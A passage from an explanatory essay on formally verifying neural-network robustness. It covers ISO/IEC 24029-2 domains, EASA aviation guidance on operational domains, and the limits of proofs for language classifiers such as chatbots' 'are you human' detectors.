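Differences in hardware and preprocessing can add up. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy varied by 6% across a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. A proof about the network file alone could not have revealed that variation.

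### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the international standard for this kind of proof. It defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". This definition assumes a mapping between the input space, which contains the inputs, and the problem space, which contains the environment. In one example, a system that captures faces needs faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of the face visible. A program can check the size by counting pixels, but a verifier query has no variable for how much of a face is visible.

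The standard requires a domain to have clearly defined attributes and recommends that the robustness specification set limits on those attributes. A claim that the network's output is stable must state the input domain and output values it applies to. It must also hold throughout the domain, not only for the training or validation examples.

Boxes around 200 test photographs would not support a stability claim about "road signs in daylight". However, the standard gives pixel intensity as an example of an attribute, so developers could apparently meet the requirement by declaring the boxes themselves to be the domain. A reviewer should therefore read the declared domain before the proof.

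The ISO/IEC standard describes verifying robustness to changes in the environment through "proxy specifications". It notes that meaningful input limits are harder to define when individual inputs have no meaning of their own, and gives aircraft collision avoidance as an example of the easier case, where they do. A draft third part of the series covers methodology for statistical methods, which suit the steps that developers can only measure.

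Aviation regulators start from the operating conditions. In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told other authorities that it expects evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain" (EASA, 2026). It suggests that authorities ask, "What are the boundaries of its intended operational domain?" It also suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect changes in the data after deployment.

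According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers have to define the conditions in which the machine-learning part of a system must operate, called its operational design domain. For ACAS Xu, this domain could largely be a list of limits in feet and radians, which a compiler can translate. For a runway camera, it would include weather, lighting and the state of the paint, and a proof over rotation and brightness would cover only part of it.

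EASA also says that AI-based tools used by organisations in safety-related work should go through qualification if people rely on their output without independently verifying it. Qualification is a formal assessment of whether a tool can be trusted for a particular use. By that reasoning, a generator that stands in for a camera in a proof would probably need qualification, because the result depends on the images it produces.

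EASA studied formal methods in ForMuLA, a joint project with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023. The project used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for maintenance on the ground. EASA did not recommend a particular tool, but concluded that formal methods could help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several certification objectives, although the tools would need to scale to larger problems.

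In slides about the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) also asks how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of its operational design domain, and compares these inputs to the abnormal inputs in conventional tests of airborne software. This matters for any verified region, because the guarantee doesn't extend beyond it. The car's software can check whether a reading exceeds 3.25 metres and switch to a fallback, but a camera system can't easily check whether the proof covers the current view.

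Much of the aviation framework is still provisional. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper and opened it to comments for ten weeks. SAE and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, have a joint working group on the development process for AI systems. Its standard is numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

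The European committee responsible for standards under the AI Act, CEN/CLC/JTC 21, collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2, but that doesn't establish that following the standard satisfies the Act. EASA's questions concern conditions in the world, whereas a robustness proof concerns vectors, so the applicant would also have to supply the mapping between the two and the evidence for it.

### The argument that the gap cannot be closed

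Casadio and colleagues argue that no embedding function can arrange sentences perfectly by meaning, because no effective procedure can compute whether two sentences are similar in meaning. The same argument could apply to open scenes such as city streets, where nobody has a procedure for deciding whether two photographs show the same situation.

The claim about computation is too strong if taken literally. A program can solve any problem with finitely many cases by looking up the answers in a table, and ISO/IEC notes that sentence length is always bounded in practice. But a table for ten-word sentences would need about 10⁴⁷ rows, and people wouldn't agree on what to put in it. Casadio and colleagues' two annotators often disagreed about which rephrasings still had the right label. The obstacle is the lack of an agreed definition and a practical way to apply it.

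A requirement may be verifiable even though no embedding is perfect. The embedding can miss some similarities of meaning, as long as some input region contains the vectors of all the sentences the requirement covers and none of the vectors of sentences with a different right answer.

A better argument extends Xie and colleagues' point about defining a stop sign. If developers had a perfect region for questions about whether a chatbot is human, a short program could recognise every such question by checking whether its vector lies inside it. So if developers need a classifier because nobody can say exactly which sentences count, they can't have a perfect region for verifying it.

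This also explains why the gap can close for aircraft. The condition "an intruder is directly ahead and moving closer" is a list of limits in physical units, and the network's task is to choose a response. The network is still useful when we know exactly when the condition applies, because we still have to decide which way to turn. For the chatbot, recognising the condition is the network's whole task. Requirements on language can avoid the problem only by covering less, as when Jia and colleagues limited theirs to word replacements from a fixed list.

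A similar dispute concerns formal guarantees for advanced AI. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. Critics doubt that anyone can model people and societies accurately enough, or define harm precisely enough. The proposal makes its assumptions explicit, so reviewers can examine and test them, as they can with a conversion declared in *Vehicle*. But the proof can't establish that the world model is accurate, or that the definition of harm matches what people mean by it.

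Even if some mismatch always remains, the argument doesn't establish how large it is. Developers can also choose which kind of mismatch to accept. A region that fills the whole input space covers every question about identity, but only a classifier that always answers "yes" would pass verification. For Casadio and colleagues' filter, wrongly answering "yes" does little harm.

They respond to the remaining mismatch by measuring it and reporting it alongside the proof. They found an embedding error of at most 0.09% of regions, but this doesn't measure how many real questions the regions miss. If α is the share of questions about identity whose vectors fall outside every verified region, the classifier misses at most a share α of those questions, because it gets every question inside the regions right, apart from rounding and implementation errors.

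In Casadio and colleagues' best results for this measure, 21.65% of varied robot questions and 70.60% of varied medical queries were inside verified regions. The proofs therefore show that the classifiers miss at most about 78% and 29% of such questions. In direct tests on varied questions, the same two classifiers missed only about 6% and 5%. The limits are valid for questions like those in the sample, but they are much weaker than the test results. They may also be too low, because some of the sample questions probably helped to build the regions.

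The proofs make retesting unnecessary for questions inside the regions, and no change to the vector can alter the answer as long as the vector stays inside. A reviewer could therefore accept a report that gives the verified share, the test results for the rest and the source of the sample questions. Casadio and colleagues point out that a law requiring disclosure would, in theory, demand 100% accuracy, which no sample can establish. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the effect on safety, and measured error rates can be part of that evidence.
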